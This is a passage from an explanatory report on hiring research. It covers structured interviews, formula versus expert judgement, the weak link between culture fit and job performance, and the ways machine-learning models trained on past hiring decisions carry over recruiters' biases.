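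Impression management has more influence on interviewers who both ask the questions and rate the answers than on observers who only rate. Structure may also weaken this influence. In an earlier meta-analysis that Peck and Levashina cite, ratings in structured interviews correlated .26 with self-promotion and .13 with other-focused tactics. Both correlations are well below .47, although the studies didn't all measure the same behaviour.

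### What each part of structure removes

An interview can be more or less structured. A 1997 list by Campion and colleagues, which researchers still use, has 15 components of structure, and an employer can adopt any number of them. *The Structured Employment Interview* (Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, 2014) found that 104 structured interviews described in research from 1997 to 2010 used about six of these components on average. The table lists nine components, the source of error each should remove, and the share of those interviews that used it.

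| Component | What it should remove | Share using it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions based on a job analysis | Topics that have nothing to do with the work | 71% |
| Same questions for everyone | Score differences that come from easier or harder questions | 74% |
| Limits on prompts and follow-ups | The chance to keep asking until the answers fit a first impression | 27% |
| Rating scales with example answers | Each interviewer's private standard for a good answer | 66% |
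| Separate rating for each answer | The spread of one strong or weak answer to all the others | 71% |
| Detailed notes | Reliance on memory | 19% |
| Several interviewers | One person's quirks | 45% |
| No discussion of applicants between interviews | One interviewer's influence on another | 4% |
| Scores combined by formula | Weights that change from one applicant to the next | 11% |

A job analysis is a study of what the work involves and which skills it takes. For the benefits office, it would probably produce questions about distressed claimants and complicated forms, and none about Ana's hobbies. Job analysis is the component that addresses dilution most directly, because it keeps irrelevant facts from reaching the interviewer. Asking everyone the same questions and limiting follow-ups work against sensemaking, because an interviewer who has decided that Ana is calm under pressure can't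 then spend ten minutes collecting examples of it.

Notes and separate scores help an interviewer remember and compare answers. People remember vivid and recent answers best, so an interviewer who waits until the end to score may forget a good but plain answer from the first five minutes. Bohnet recommends scoring each answer as soon as the applicant gives it. She also suggests comparing all the applicants' answers to one question before moving on to the next, with the earlier scores hidden. Interviewers who do this often find that an applicant they liked gave superb answers to some questions and poor answers to others, which an overall impression would have obscured.

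Using several interviewers helps most if they work independently. Bohnet advises against panel interviews, arguing that four separate interviews give an employer four pieces of evidence while a joint interview gives only one. She recommends that interviewers submit their scores before they meet to discuss any candidate.

Even a scripted interview usually starts with small talk. Levashina and colleagues point out that people form impressions quickly, so a chat meant to put an applicant at ease can affect the ratings before the first official question. Only 5% of the interviews they reviewed were reported to limit small talk.

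The reasons for each component are plausible, but researchers know much less about how much each contributes. Campion and colleagues built their list by reasoning. Levashina and colleagues asked 30 experts to check it, but the experts judged only whether each component concerned the interview's content or its evaluation. Levashina and colleagues leave open whether six components are enough and what more would add.

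### Formula or judgement

The last row of the table applies to any hiring process that collects more than one piece of information. Suppose the benefits office has five interview ratings and a work sample score for Ana. It can combine these with a formula, such as a simple average, or a manager can look them over and judge how good she seems.

Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, gathered 25 samples from 17 studies that combined information about the same kind of applicants both by formula and by expert judgment. The formula never used information that the experts lacked, and in many cases the experts had more. The correlations below are averages across these samples, not corrected for range restriction or noise in the criterion.

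| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
| Student grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | .47 | .46 |

Kuncel and colleagues describe formulas as improving on judgement by more than 50% in predicting job performance, which is probably too high. The correlations they list for the nine job performance samples, weighted by sample size, average about .38 for formulas and .28 for judgement, an improvement of about a third. Some of the formulas also had an advantage because researchers tested them on the same data they had used to fit the weights. Kuncel and colleagues adjusted for this, and under the strictest adjustment the formulas' lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes.

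Five of the job performance samples avoid the problem because their formulas gave every score equal weight and so had nothing to fit. In those samples, the averages are about .32 for formulas and .22 for judgement. The benefits office could therefore expect to gain from a plain average without data of its own. Outside hiring, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found a smaller advantage. Across studies of health and behaviour, formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and clearly beat experts in a third to a half of the studies.

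Experts lose accuracy mainly because they weight scores inconsistently. A manager might give great weight to one applicant's interpersonal rating because one answer was memorable, then judge the next applicant mostly on the work sample. Researchers can estimate the average weight an expert has given to each score in past judgements and build a formula from those weights. This formula usually predicts outcomes better than the expert it is based on. The expert's departures from the formula could reflect insight into particular people, but studies that measure how much they add to its accuracy find little or nothing.

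Kuncel and colleagues argue that formulas remain useful even though, as defenders of judgement point out, formulas can't detect changes in jobs. They say that the main dimensions of jobs have been quite stable, and that a weighted sum keeps most of its accuracy when the ideal weights shift, as long as no factor that predicted good performance starts to predict poor performance. They add that small employers without the data to set weights can take them from published research or from several experts' opinions. People are still needed to collect much of the information, which the experts in these studies did better than combining it.

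Managers can override a formula's score. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied what happened when they did, at 15 firms hiring for similar low-skilled service jobs. The firms had introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers who had previously relied on interviews and résumés now saw the rating too, but could still hire whom they liked. New hires stayed about 25% longer after the test was introduced. Longer stays matter in these jobs because the typical worker leaves after 99 days, several weeks of which are spent in paid training.

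Hoffman and colleagues then counted exceptions, cases in which a recruiter hired a yellow applicant instead of a green one, or a red applicant instead of a yellow or green one. On average, the 445 recruiters made 22% of the exceptions they could have made, and some consistently made more than others. Recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher, or about 10 percentage points, went with stays that were 6% to 7% shorter, even among recruiters at the same location with similar applicants. If recruiters had overridden the test only when they knew something it didn't capture, those who made more exceptions should have hired better staff.

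The recruiters may have had bad luck with their applicants, or green applicants may have turned them down, since the data don't include refused offers. Hoffman and colleagues tested both possibilities. The pattern held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where refusals are less likely to explain an exception. They also compared higher-rated applicants whom a recruiter passed over and hired in a later month with the lower-rated applicants hired first. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed 14% longer than the red applicant, and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed 12% longer. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed 4% longer, but that estimate is too noisy to rely on.

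The study found no sign that recruiters accepted shorter stays in exchange for faster workers, though it had data on output per hour for only a quarter of hires. Among those hires, more exceptions went with slightly lower output, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

The study doesn't show whether the recruiters were biased or mistaken, or separate the interview's influence from that of whatever else they relied on. It also compares recruiters who chose to make more or fewer exceptions, not recruiters randomly assigned to do so. Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's private knowledge may be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks, or where the manager will work with the person hired. These recruiters generally did not supervise the people they chose.

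### Informing and recruiting applicants

Employers have reasons to interview applicants besides prediction. An interview lets applicants ask about the job and decide whether they want it. Interviewed applicants may also feel more committed and be more likely to accept an offer, which could lead to better hires. Dana and colleagues report this argument without testing it. They object to assuming that interviews are therefore harmless, since their first study suggests that an interview can make the choice of candidate worse.

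An employer can keep the benefit of informal conversation without the harm by separating it from scoring. One of Campion's 15 components is taking no questions from applicants until the scored interview is over, though only 6% of the interviews that Levashina and colleagues reviewed did so. The benefits office could score Ana's answers, close the form, and then take her questions. It could also save the informal conversation for people who already have an offer.

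Some managers also want an open conversation because it might reveal a rare, decisive fact that prepared questions would miss, such as an unusual talent or a serious problem. Psychologists call these facts "broken legs", after Paul Meehl's example of a person whose broken leg upsets an otherwise reliable prediction about how they will spend the evening. Meehl argued that if people were good at spotting such facts, they would predict better than formulas, and they don't. Dana and colleagues object that Meehl treats all errors as equally serious, while an employer might accept many small mistakes to avoid one disastrous hire. They still doubt that interviewers can spot broken legs, because people who find meaning in random answers will probably see them where there are none.

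## Does culture fit predict job performance?

Interviewers form a sense of culture fit, among other impressions, from an open conversation. Employers use "culture fit" to mean at least three different things. Most of the research covers only one of these, and a different one most influences job offers.

### Three meanings of culture fit

Psychologists study person-organisation fit, the match between a person's values and those of the organisation. They often measure it with the Organizational Culture Profile, a set of 54 values that people sort into nine categories, from most to least characteristic. Someone who knows the organisation sorts the values to describe it, and an applicant sorts them to describe herself. Her fit score is the correlation between the two descriptions.

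Managers may instead mean their own impression from the interview of whether an applicant would fit in, which they may record as a single rating. Or they may mean how similar the applicant is to current staff in background, hobbies or manner.

Measures of culture fit can disagree about the same person. Suppose the benefits office ranks five values from 1 to 5, with 5 for the most characteristic. Ana ranks the same values for herself, and her interviewer ranks them based on how she came across.

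| Value | The office | Ana's own ranking | The interviewer's view of Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Teamwork | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Speed | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Taking risks | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The correlation between two rankings of five values is 1 − 6D/120, where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Ana's own ranking gives a D of 2, so her measured fit is .90. The interviewer mistook her short answers for impatience, and the interviewer's ranking of her values gives a D of 26 and a perceived fit of −.30. The interviewer rates her 2 out of 5 for culture fit. But Ana went to the same college as most of the desk staff and plays in the same football league, so a manager who judged fit by similarity to the staff would call her an excellent fit.

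### How well measured fit predicts performance

*The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making* (Arthur, Bell and colleagues, 2006) pooled 36 samples with 5,377 people. The average raw correlation between person-organisation fit and job performance was .12, or .15 after correction for noise in both measures. Correcting only the performance ratings, as in the interview estimates, also gives about .15.

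This is well below the .42 for structured interviews and a little below the .19 for unstructured ones. An employer that hired the top 20% of applicants by measured fit would gain about 0.21 standard deviations of performance, compared with 0.59 from a typical structured interview. Results varied a lot between samples. If the true validities follow a normal curve, about one in six is zero or negative.

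All the people in these performance studies already had the job, even where researchers measured fit first and performance later. That could make the estimate too low, because staff may vary less in fit than applicants do. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider's 1987 theory holds that people apply to organisations that resemble them, organisations choose people who resemble current members, and those who don't match tend to leave. Arthur and colleagues lacked the information to correct for this, but they doubt that the effect is severe. Some studies of work attitudes did include applicants, and fit predicted later attitudes slightly less well for them (.37) than for existing staff (.44).

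*Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work* (Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson, 2005) drew on 110 studies of person-organisation fit, while Arthur and colleagues drew on 46 sources. The table gives the corrected correlations from both. Contextual performance includes helping colleagues.

| Outcome | Arthur and colleagues | Kristof-Brown and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Overall job performance | .15 | .07 |
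| Task performance | .10 | .13 |
| Contextual performance | .22 | .27 |
| Staying in the job | .24 | .14 |
| Job satisfaction | .36 | .44 |
| Commitment to the organisation | .31 | .51 |

The two reviews are closer than they look in the top row. Arthur and colleagues' .15 pools every kind of performance measure. Kristof-Brown and colleagues' .07 leaves out studies that measured task or contextual performance separately, and averaging their three performance figures by sample size gives about .13, though that average may count some people more than once.

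Hoffman and Woehr (2006), in *A quantitative review of the relationship between person–organization fit and behavioral outcomes*, also found weak to moderate links between fit and job performance, turnover and citizenship behaviour, which is closely related to contextual performance. Tsai, Chen and Chen (2012), in *Incremental Validity of Person-Organization Fit Over the Big Five Personality Measures*, quote two of that review's figures, .28 for task performance and .26 for citizenship behaviour. These probably cover only studies that compared employees' values with an independent description of the organisation, because the performance figure that Tsai and colleagues quote from Arthur and colleagues is restricted to such studies. That figure is only .12. The .28 is based on 5,712 people, so it is hard to dismiss, but neither of the other two reviews supports a figure that high.

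Most of this research comes from Western countries, and the importance of fit may vary by culture. Oh, Guay and colleagues (2014), in *Fit Happens Globally*, compared 96 studies from East Asia, Europe and North America. Fit with the organisation and the job had stronger effects in North America than in East Asia, while the reverse was true of fit with one's group and supervisor. They describe the results for job performance as less clear, so the comparison gives employers in any region little reason to expect fit to predict performance much better.

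### Why the estimates vary

Some researchers measure fit by asking people directly how well they fit. Others ask a person to describe their own values and the organisation's, then calculate the match. The most independent method takes the two descriptions from different sources. Arthur and colleagues found corrected correlations with performance of .21 for direct judgements, .16 for matches calculated from one person's descriptions and .12 for those calculated from separate sources.

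Same-source bias could produce this pattern. Employees who are happy at work may report both that they fit in and that they perform well, so the two answers would correlate even if fit had no effect on performance. Kristof-Brown and colleagues checked for this by grouping studies by who rated the person, the organisation and the person's performance.

| Performance measure | One person rated everything | Some ratings shared a source | No shared source |
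|---|---|---|---|
| Task | .18 | .14 | .04 |
| Contextual | .45 | .27 | .06 |
| Overall | .22 | −.02 | .18 |

For task and contextual performance, the correlation almost vanishes when the ratings come from different people, although the .06 comes from only three samples with 629 people. The bottom row doesn't follow this pattern, and same-source bias can't explain its middle figure. That figure comes from 3,700 of the 5,827 people in the overall performance studies and is the main reason Kristof-Brown and colleagues' overall estimate is as low as .07.

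When researchers measure fit seems to matter less. Arthur and colleagues found a correlation between fit and performance of .12 when researchers measured fit an average of nine months before performance, and .14 when they measured both on the same day. How researchers calculate fit may matter more. Scores that correlate two value profiles, as in Ana's example, predicted performance better (.13) than scores that add up the differences between the profiles (.05).

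A single fit score also doesn't show the direction of a mismatch. Kristof-Brown and colleagues reviewed 25 studies that avoid this problem by treating the person's values and the organisation's as separate predictors. Most of the studies of person-organisation fit suggest that people's attitudes to work are much worse when they want more of something than the organisation provides, but hardly any worse when it provides more than they want. Ana might not mind if the benefits office had more teamwork than she wanted, but she might become dissatisfied if it had less. The two mismatches could still produce the same fit score.

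### The role of work attitudes

In both reviews, fit is more closely related to how people feel about their work than to how well they do it. Arthur and colleagues therefore asked whether fit affects performance mainly by making people more satisfied. When they used path analysis to account for job satisfaction, commitment and intention to leave, the link between fit and performance fell from .15 to .06, and the link between fit and staying fell from .24 to .12.

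They see this as a reason for caution about hiring on fit. An employer that selects for fit may be selecting people who will be content. US federal guidelines on hiring tests accept outcomes such as work performance, error rates and length of service as evidence that a test is job-related, but they don't list job satisfaction. If a fit measure had an adverse impact, the employer could not defend the measure by showing that the people it hired were happier.

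The legal point is sound, but the drop to .06 doesn't make fit a worse predictor. If good fit makes people satisfied and satisfaction makes them work better, an employer that hires on fit still benefits from the full .15. The employer can't select on the attitudes themselves, because applicants don't have any attitudes to the job yet. The analysis also can't establish whether fit and satisfaction came before good performance. People who perform well may become more satisfied and feel that they fit in, in which case hiring for fit would gain even less than .15 suggests.

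### What interviewers' impressions reflect

Employers usually have an interviewer judge fit and rarely ask applicants to sort 54 values. *The Role of Person-Organization Fit in Organizational Selection Decisions* (Cable and Judge, 1995), an early version of an article published in 1997, examined what interviewers' fit ratings reflect. Recruiters from 35 organisations interviewed students at a large US university and rated how well each student fitted the recruiter's organisation. The recruiters also sorted 40 values to describe each applicant and, months later, their own organisation. The applicants sorted the same values to describe themselves. Cable and Judge could then measure each applicant's fit in two ways, using either the values the recruiter perceived or those the applicant reported. The analysis covered 110 interviews.

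Interviewers' fit ratings correlated .67 with the match in values they perceived. The ratings correlated less strongly with the match based on applicants' own reports, at .15 in the paper's table and .22 in its text. Once Cable and Judge controlled for the perceived match, the reported match no longer helped explain the ratings. Interviewers were judging values, but the values they perceived often differed from those applicants reported. Their fit ratings also correlated .52 with how much they liked the applicant, .32 with physical attractiveness and .25 with grades.

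These fit ratings correlated .84 with the interviewer's hiring recommendation and .52 with whether the applicant received a job offer. Both figures may be inflated, because Cable and Judge asked each recruiter to describe at least one successful and one unsuccessful applicant, which probably left out many middling ones. Recruiters who had already decided to recommend someone may also have described that person's values flatteringly. Cable and Judge tested two models that reversed the direction of influence, and both fitted the data less well. But the recruiters gave their descriptions, fit ratings and recommendations in the same survey, so which came first remains uncertain.

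An earlier study by Adkins, Russell and Werbel, which Cable and Judge discuss, found that fit ratings had only a small effect on who was invited to a second interview. The pooled evidence in Kristof-Brown and colleagues' review is closer to Cable and Judge's result. Job offers correlated .50 with directly judged fit and .03 with calculated fit, each based on six samples. Past offers, which a hiring model might learn from, therefore reflect interviewers' impressions to a considerable degree and measured values hardly at all.

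Cable and Judge didn't follow the applicants into their jobs, so their study can't show whether the fit ratings predicted performance. As a rough estimate, if fit ratings correlate .22 with the actual match in values, and that match correlates .12 with performance, then the ratings would correlate only about .03 with performance through shared values. Any stronger correlation would have to come from something else the interviewer noticed, such as competence or an ability to get on with people, which other ratings in the same interview might already capture.

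There is little direct evidence on whether interviewers' fit scores predict job performance. None of the performance studies that Arthur and colleagues found used applicants, so none tested a fit judgement made during hiring. The .21 for directly judged fit doesn't answer the question either, because most of those judgements come from employees who already know the organisation. The closest available figure is the .19 for unstructured interviews, but it combines impressions of fit with everything else the interviewer thought. It would be a mistake to quote .15 as the validity of an interviewer's culture-fit score, or to claim that research has shown such scores to be worthless.

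### Likeness to current staff

*Hiring as Cultural Matching* (Rivera, 2012) studied how leading US investment banks, law firms and management consultancies chose graduates, using interviews with 120 people involved in hiring and observation of one hiring committee. Employers looked for competent candidates who also resembled them in leisure pursuits, experiences and self-presentation, and they often cared more about shared culture than about productivity alone. According to *Playmates vs. Professionals*, a trade-press account in Chief Learning Officer, more than 70% of the evaluators at law firms named fit as their most important criterion.

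These firms' interviews left plenty of room for such preferences. Rivera describes the interviewers as working professionals who had minimal training in interviewing and might later have to work closely with the people they chose. Law firms tested interpersonal skills through informal conversation alone, while consultancies added a business problem that took 20 to 30 minutes. Recruiting committees typically gave the interviews more weight than the résumés.

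These firms have a reasonable argument for hiring people who are similar to their staff. New staff work more than 65 hours a week, often in teams, and people who share interests may find it easier to trust one another. Most applicants also come from a short list of prestigious universities and have already passed a résumé screen, so choosing the more congenial of two candidates may sacrifice little ability, though the risk would be greater for an employer with a more varied pool.

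Rivera set out to explain who gets hired. The study doesn't compare the later performance of similar and dissimilar hires, so it gives no estimate of how well similarity predicts performance. Rivera also acknowledges that the findings may not generalise far because the study covers an unusual group of employers.

Culture fit is most likely to disadvantage some groups when it means having similar hobbies and experiences, because these often depend on where people grew up and how much money their families had. QIC-WD's *Employee Fit* (2022), a research summary for child welfare agencies, warns that supervisors and team members on hiring panels may choose people who resemble them over people who suit the job. Evidence on how fit measures affect different groups is scarce. Arthur and colleagues cite one study of firefighters in which White people scored 0.39 standard deviations higher than African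 Americans on a fit measure, compared with 1.05 on a multiple-choice test. They see little reason to expect large group differences in values, but they worry more about subjective fit ratings, which can reflect an interviewer's personal preferences.

### The case for hiring on fit

Retention is the best argument for considering fit. The raw correlation between fit and staying is .21 in Arthur and colleagues' review and .13 in Kristof-Brown and colleagues'. Suppose half of the benefits office's new staff normally leave within a year. If these correlations held among applicants, hiring the top 20% by measured fit would lower that share to about 35% with a correlation of .21, or 41% with .13. For an employer that spends weeks training each new person, the lower turnover could be worth more than the small gain in performance.

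Tsai and colleagues summarise a 2007 study by McCulloch and Turban of call-centre workers, whose job had high turnover. Person-organisation fit helped to predict who stayed, even after the researchers accounted for cognitive ability, but it didn't improve predictions of overall job performance.

The wider evidence on turnover is limited, though. Arthur and colleagues had only eight samples, with 2,476 people, and the results varied so much that some true correlations could be zero or negative. Matching on values had a stronger correlation (.38 after correction), but that estimate comes from just five samples with 942 people. Kristof-Brown and colleagues found almost no correlation (.03) between fit and how long current staff had been in their jobs. That finding does not support the claim that fit predicts who stays, though it is weaker evidence than a study that follows people until they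 leave.

Supporters of fit also expect it to improve cooperation, and the correlations of .22 and .27 with contextual performance seem to support this. Tsai and colleagues found something similar among high-tech professionals in Taiwan, where fit predicted contextual performance. However, Kristof-Brown and colleagues found a correlation of .06 in studies with no shared raters, which makes the effect doubtful. Some supporters argue that the benefits appear in the performance of the whole organisation, so studies of individuals miss them. That is possible, but Arthur and colleagues note that the best-known proposal to hire for the organisation included no data on this point. Some researchers also worry that too much agreement encourages groupthink.

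Fit can also change after someone is hired. Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues studied this in 2018 at a mid-sized technology firm, using about 10 million internal emails to track how closely employees' language matched that of their colleagues. Employees who adapted quickly in their early months were less likely to be forced out, though no less likely to leave by choice. Those who adapted well but later drifted away from their colleagues' language tended to leave by choice. An interview score could not have recorded either change. The study covers one firm, and language is only one sign of culture, but the findings suggest that employers should not treat fit as a fixed trait.

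Employers may be able to encourage that adaptation. QIC-WD reports that new staff feel they fit better when they have a mentor or role model and when colleagues affirm who they are. These are correlations, so they don't prove that mentoring creates fit. Arthur and colleagues suggest that fit may be more useful after hiring, such as for deciding where to place people. They advise employers not to use it to choose whom to hire without first checking its validity in their own workplace.

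An employer that still wants to select for values can at least name them and ask about them in a structured interview. If the benefits office cares about fairness, it could ask every applicant about a time when following a rule seemed unfair to someone they were helping, and what they did. Interviewers would score the answers the same way they score answers about interpersonal skills. Ana's short answers would then lower her score only if they contained less of what the office had decided to look for.

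This approach has the advantages of structure, but there is almost no direct evidence for it. Arthur and colleagues cite a 2001 meta-analysis by Huffcutt and colleagues in which highly structured interviews that assessed organisational fit seemed to predict performance, but that result was based on only four studies. Applicants might also read the office's values on its website and claim to share them. In Cable and Judge's study, applicants who habitually adjust how they present themselves received barely higher fit ratings than others. This is mildly reassuring, but the interviews in that study didn't use scored questions about values.

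The office would need to record the fairness score separately from Ana's other ratings and from any general comment about fit. After it had hired enough people, it could check whether the score predicted their performance or how long they stayed. Until then, it has little reason to give that score more weight than her ratings on the skills the job requires.

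## What does a model learn when it is trained on past hiring decisions?

If the benefits office gives its archive to a software vendor, the vendor will have far more hiring labels than performance labels, because only the few applicants who started work have a supervisor's rating. Training on the hiring labels is convenient, but the model's scores will then estimate how likely an applicant is to be hired rather than how well they would do the job.

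### A prediction of what managers would decide

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) compare the data for such a model to a spreadsheet. Each row is a past applicant, one column holds the label, and the other columns hold facts from the application. Training finds the combination of facts that best predicts the label, which becomes the rule for scoring new applicants. A new applicant's score is roughly the average label of the past applicants who resemble her.

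If the label is the invitation to interview, and recruiters invited 15 of the 50 past applicants whose résumés were most like Ana's, her score is about .30. This score estimates the chance that the office's recruiters would invite her. It would stay the same if the office deleted every supervisor's rating from its files. More elaborate methods, such as a large language model tuned on the office's past invitations, also estimate what recruiters would do.

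The score may still help predict performance, because recruiters' decisions may help predict it. But everything else that influenced those decisions also influences the score. Kleinberg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important way a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it.

### What each hiring label records

The office's files contain four hiring labels, and each mixes a judgement about the applicant with other things.

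| Label | Who has one | Judgement it records | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | All 200 applicants | A recruiter's view of the résumé | The recruiter's strictness, the number of interview slots |
| Interview score | The 40 interviewed | An interviewer's view of the answers | Liking for the applicant, the interviewer's leniency |
| Offer | The 40 interviewed | A manager's final choice | The number of vacancies, who else applied |
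| Hire | The 8 who got offers | The same final choice | Whether the applicant accepted |

A résumé screener's strictness can greatly affect an applicant's chance of getting an interview. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 firm for jobs such as consulting and data science. The firm assigned applicants to screeners at random. For similar jobs, a screener at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th.

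The later labels also depend on the earlier decisions. The chance that an applicant ends up with a "yes" in the hire column is

chance of hire = chance of invitation × chance of offer if invited × chance of acceptance if offered

In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI recruitment systems, Zhao and Wei (2026) multiply rates in this way to show why a recorded outcome doesn't measure an applicant's suitability. If six of the office's eight offers lead to a hire, the average applicant's chance is .20 × .20 × .75, or 3%. With 16 vacancies instead of eight, the offer rate (the second factor) could have doubled with the same applicants. A model trained on several years of hires will confuse good applicants with those who applied in a year with many vacancies, unless its data also include the number of vacancies.

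Hiring records also put the same "no" in the hire column for applicants who declined an offer as for those the office rejected. Murphy pointed out that the people who decline tend to be the better candidates, so a model trained on hires may give lower scores to people who resemble the office's first choices.

An employer might still want to train a model on hires. At the firm Li and colleagues studied, 90% of interviews didn't lead to a hire, and each one took skilled staff away from other work. Li and colleagues therefore used hires as their main label, but they also trained a model on offers alone. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the people the firm's recruiters chose to interview, 4.2% of those selected by the model trained on hires, and less than 2% of those selected by the model trained on offers. The firm and the method were the same, so the choice between two similar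 labels considerably changed who would get an interview.

### Counting people nobody interviewed as failures

Only 40 of the office's 200 applicants could have received an offer. A vendor training a model on offers has to decide what to do with the other 160, and Li and colleagues say it is common to record them all as a "no".

Suppose 100 of the applicants went to North College and 100 to South College. Recruiters invite 30 from North and 10 from South, and managers then make offers to five of the North applicants and three of the South applicants.

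| | North College | South College |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Invited | 30 | 10 |
| Offers | 5 | 3 |
| Offer rate among those interviewed | 17% | 30% |
| Offer rate if everyone else counts as a "no" | 5% | 3% |

Managers liked the South College applicants better when they met them. But a model trained on the bottom row would give North College applicants higher scores, because each figure in that row is the chance of an invitation multiplied by the chance of an offer. The label for interview success therefore includes the recruiters' preference for North College.

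Zhao and Wei recommend treating these later outcomes as missing. Li and colleagues did so by training their models only on people who were interviewed, because filling in a "no" for everyone else would treat the recruiter's decision as if it were correct. The drawback is that the 90 South College applicants nobody interviewed may be weaker than the ten recruiters picked. Models trained on performance records have the same gap in their data.

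### Why agreement with interviewers doesn't establish validity

Suppose the vendor trains a model on scores from the office's unstructured interviews and tests it on applicants left out of the training data. The model's scores correlate .70 with the interviewers' scores. The vendor could fairly call the model accurate at predicting interviewers' scores, but the office wants to know how well it predicts job performance.

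The average validity of unstructured interviews is .19. If the model's scores correlate .70 with interview scores and are related to performance only through them, the model's validity is .70 × .19 = .13. Hiring the top 20% of applicants by the model's scores would then raise average performance by 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for hiring by the interview scores themselves.

That condition may not hold. Measure everything in standard deviations, and split both the model's score and performance into a part that follows the interview score and a part unrelated to it:

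model score = .70 × interview score + .71 × a

performance = .19 × interview score + .98 × b

Here a and b are the unrelated parts, each with a standard deviation of 1. The weights .71 and .98 are √(1 − .70²) and √(1 − .19²), which bring each total back to a standard deviation of 1. Because neither a nor b is correlated with the interview score, the correlation between the model's score and performance is

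validity = .70 × .19 + .71 × .98 × k = .13 + .70 × k

where k is the correlation between a and b. Like any correlation, k can be anything from −1 to 1, so the model's validity can be anything from about −.57 to .83.

A value near either end is unlikely, since the leftover part of the model's score would have to predict the leftover part of performance almost perfectly. But small values of k matter too. If the model gives more weight than interviewers did to useful experience, or averages out some of their inconsistency, k could be .20. The model's validity would then be .27, and it would predict performance better than the interviews it learned from. If it instead gives more weight to polished wording that has nothing to do with the work, k could be −.20 and its validity about zero, but the vendor would still report the same .70.

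Higher agreement narrows the range, but slowly. The table assumes throughout that the interviews have a validity of .19.

| Correlation between model and interview scores | Validity if k = 0 | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | .10 | −.76 | .95 |
| .70 | .13 | −.57 | .83 |
| .90 | .17 | −.26 | .60 |
| .99 | .19 | .05 | .33 |

A model's predictions are guaranteed to correlate positively with job performance only if the square of their correlation with interview scores and the square of the interview scores' correlation with performance add up to more than 1. Interview scores correlate .19 with performance, so the model would have to correlate more than .98 with the interview scores. In McDaniel and colleagues' figures, scores from two separate interviewers correlate only .52 on average. If the interviewers' disagreements are random, no model can be expected to correlate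 more than about .72, the square root of .52, with a single interviewer's scores.

Better interviews help but don't remove the uncertainty. If the office had trained the model on structured interviews with a validity of .42, and agreement were still .70, the model's validity would be .29 if k were zero, but it could be anywhere from −.35 to .94.

Existing evaluations of automated résumé screeners typically compare them with human ratings or previous hiring decisions, according to *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026). Such a comparison can show that a model judges candidates much as recruiters did, but testing whether it predicts job performance requires measuring job performance.

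One of Li and colleagues' models agreed closely with recruiters' decisions but showed little sign of validity. They trained it to predict which applicants the firm's recruiters would interview. Given one applicant who got an interview and one who didn't, it ranked the first higher 77% of the time. But among applicants who were interviewed, those with higher scores were no more likely to be hired, and if anything slightly less likely.

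Range restriction could explain part of this, because recruiters had already turned down 95% of applicants. Li and colleagues checked by comparing strict and lenient screeners. The applicants whom strict screeners passed did no better in interviews than the larger group whom lenient screeners passed. They should have done better if screeners were good at spotting people the firm would later hire.

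Being hired is still a decision by managers. The firm had job performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data. Among workers with performance records, those the model rated more likely to get an interview were, if anything, less likely to receive a top rating or a promotion. Li and colleagues caution that such a small, selected group may be unrepresentative. The result is weak evidence that the recruiters chose badly, but it does not support the idea that a model that reproduces their choices will find better workers.

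### When past decisions are worth learning from

Past hiring decisions have some advantages as training labels, because they are plentiful and managers may know about requirements that a single performance measure leaves out. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, make this argument using data from a child-maltreatment hotline, where workers decide which calls to investigate. Existing models for such hotlines predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from home. Some children are at serious risk but are never removed, and hotline workers treated some of these cases as high-risk when models trained on removals did not.

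De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore trained a model on the workers' decisions in cases where workers seemed to agree, and on the recorded outcome everywhere else. Only one worker had assessed each call, so the researchers had to infer agreement. They trained a model to predict the workers' decisions, then checked whether each confident prediction depended on the past decisions of many workers or only a few. The combined model was significantly more precise on the high-risk cases that removal records miss.

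The benefits office could use the same idea. If a job legally requires a licence, every manager will reject applicants without one, so the office will have no performance ratings for unlicensed staff. The managers' agreement is then the only evidence in the files, but it is good evidence.

The method depends on experts being likely to be right when they agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that experts may also agree because they share a bias or a mistaken belief, and that the data alone can't show whether this is the case. In Rivera's study of elite firms, many evaluators looked for applicants with leisure pursuits like their own. A model trained on the decisions those evaluators agreed on would have learned that preference with high confidence. To trust managers' consistent decisions, an employer needs a reason from outside the hiring data, such as a legal requirement or a job analysis.

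### How a preference survives when the protected attribute is deleted

In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) consider a manager who estimates each applicant's productivity from the résumé and from impressions that the database doesn't record. The manager hires everyone whose estimated productivity is above a threshold, but sets a higher threshold for one group.

Suppose that for men and women with a certain résumé, the manager's estimates follow the same normal curve, with an average of 3.5 out of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The cutoff for hiring is 4.0 for men and 4.25 for women. The manager hires 16% of the men and 7% of the women, although the two groups are equally productive. A model trained on these decisions will give the men a score of 0.16 and the women a score of 0.07.

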